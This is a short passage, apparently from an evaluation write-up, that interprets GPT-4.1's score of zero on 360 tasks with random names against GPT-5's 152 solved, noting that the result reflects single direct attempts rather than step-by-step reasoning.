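A low score is more informative when other models succeed under the same conditions. GPT-4.1 solved none of the 360 tasks with random names, while GPT-5 solved 152 with the same prompt, so the tasks were solvable and the interface worked. However, GPT-4.1 does not reason at length before it answers. Its score of zero shows that it couldn't solve these tasks in a single direct attempt, but not how it would do if it could work step by step and correct its mistakes.
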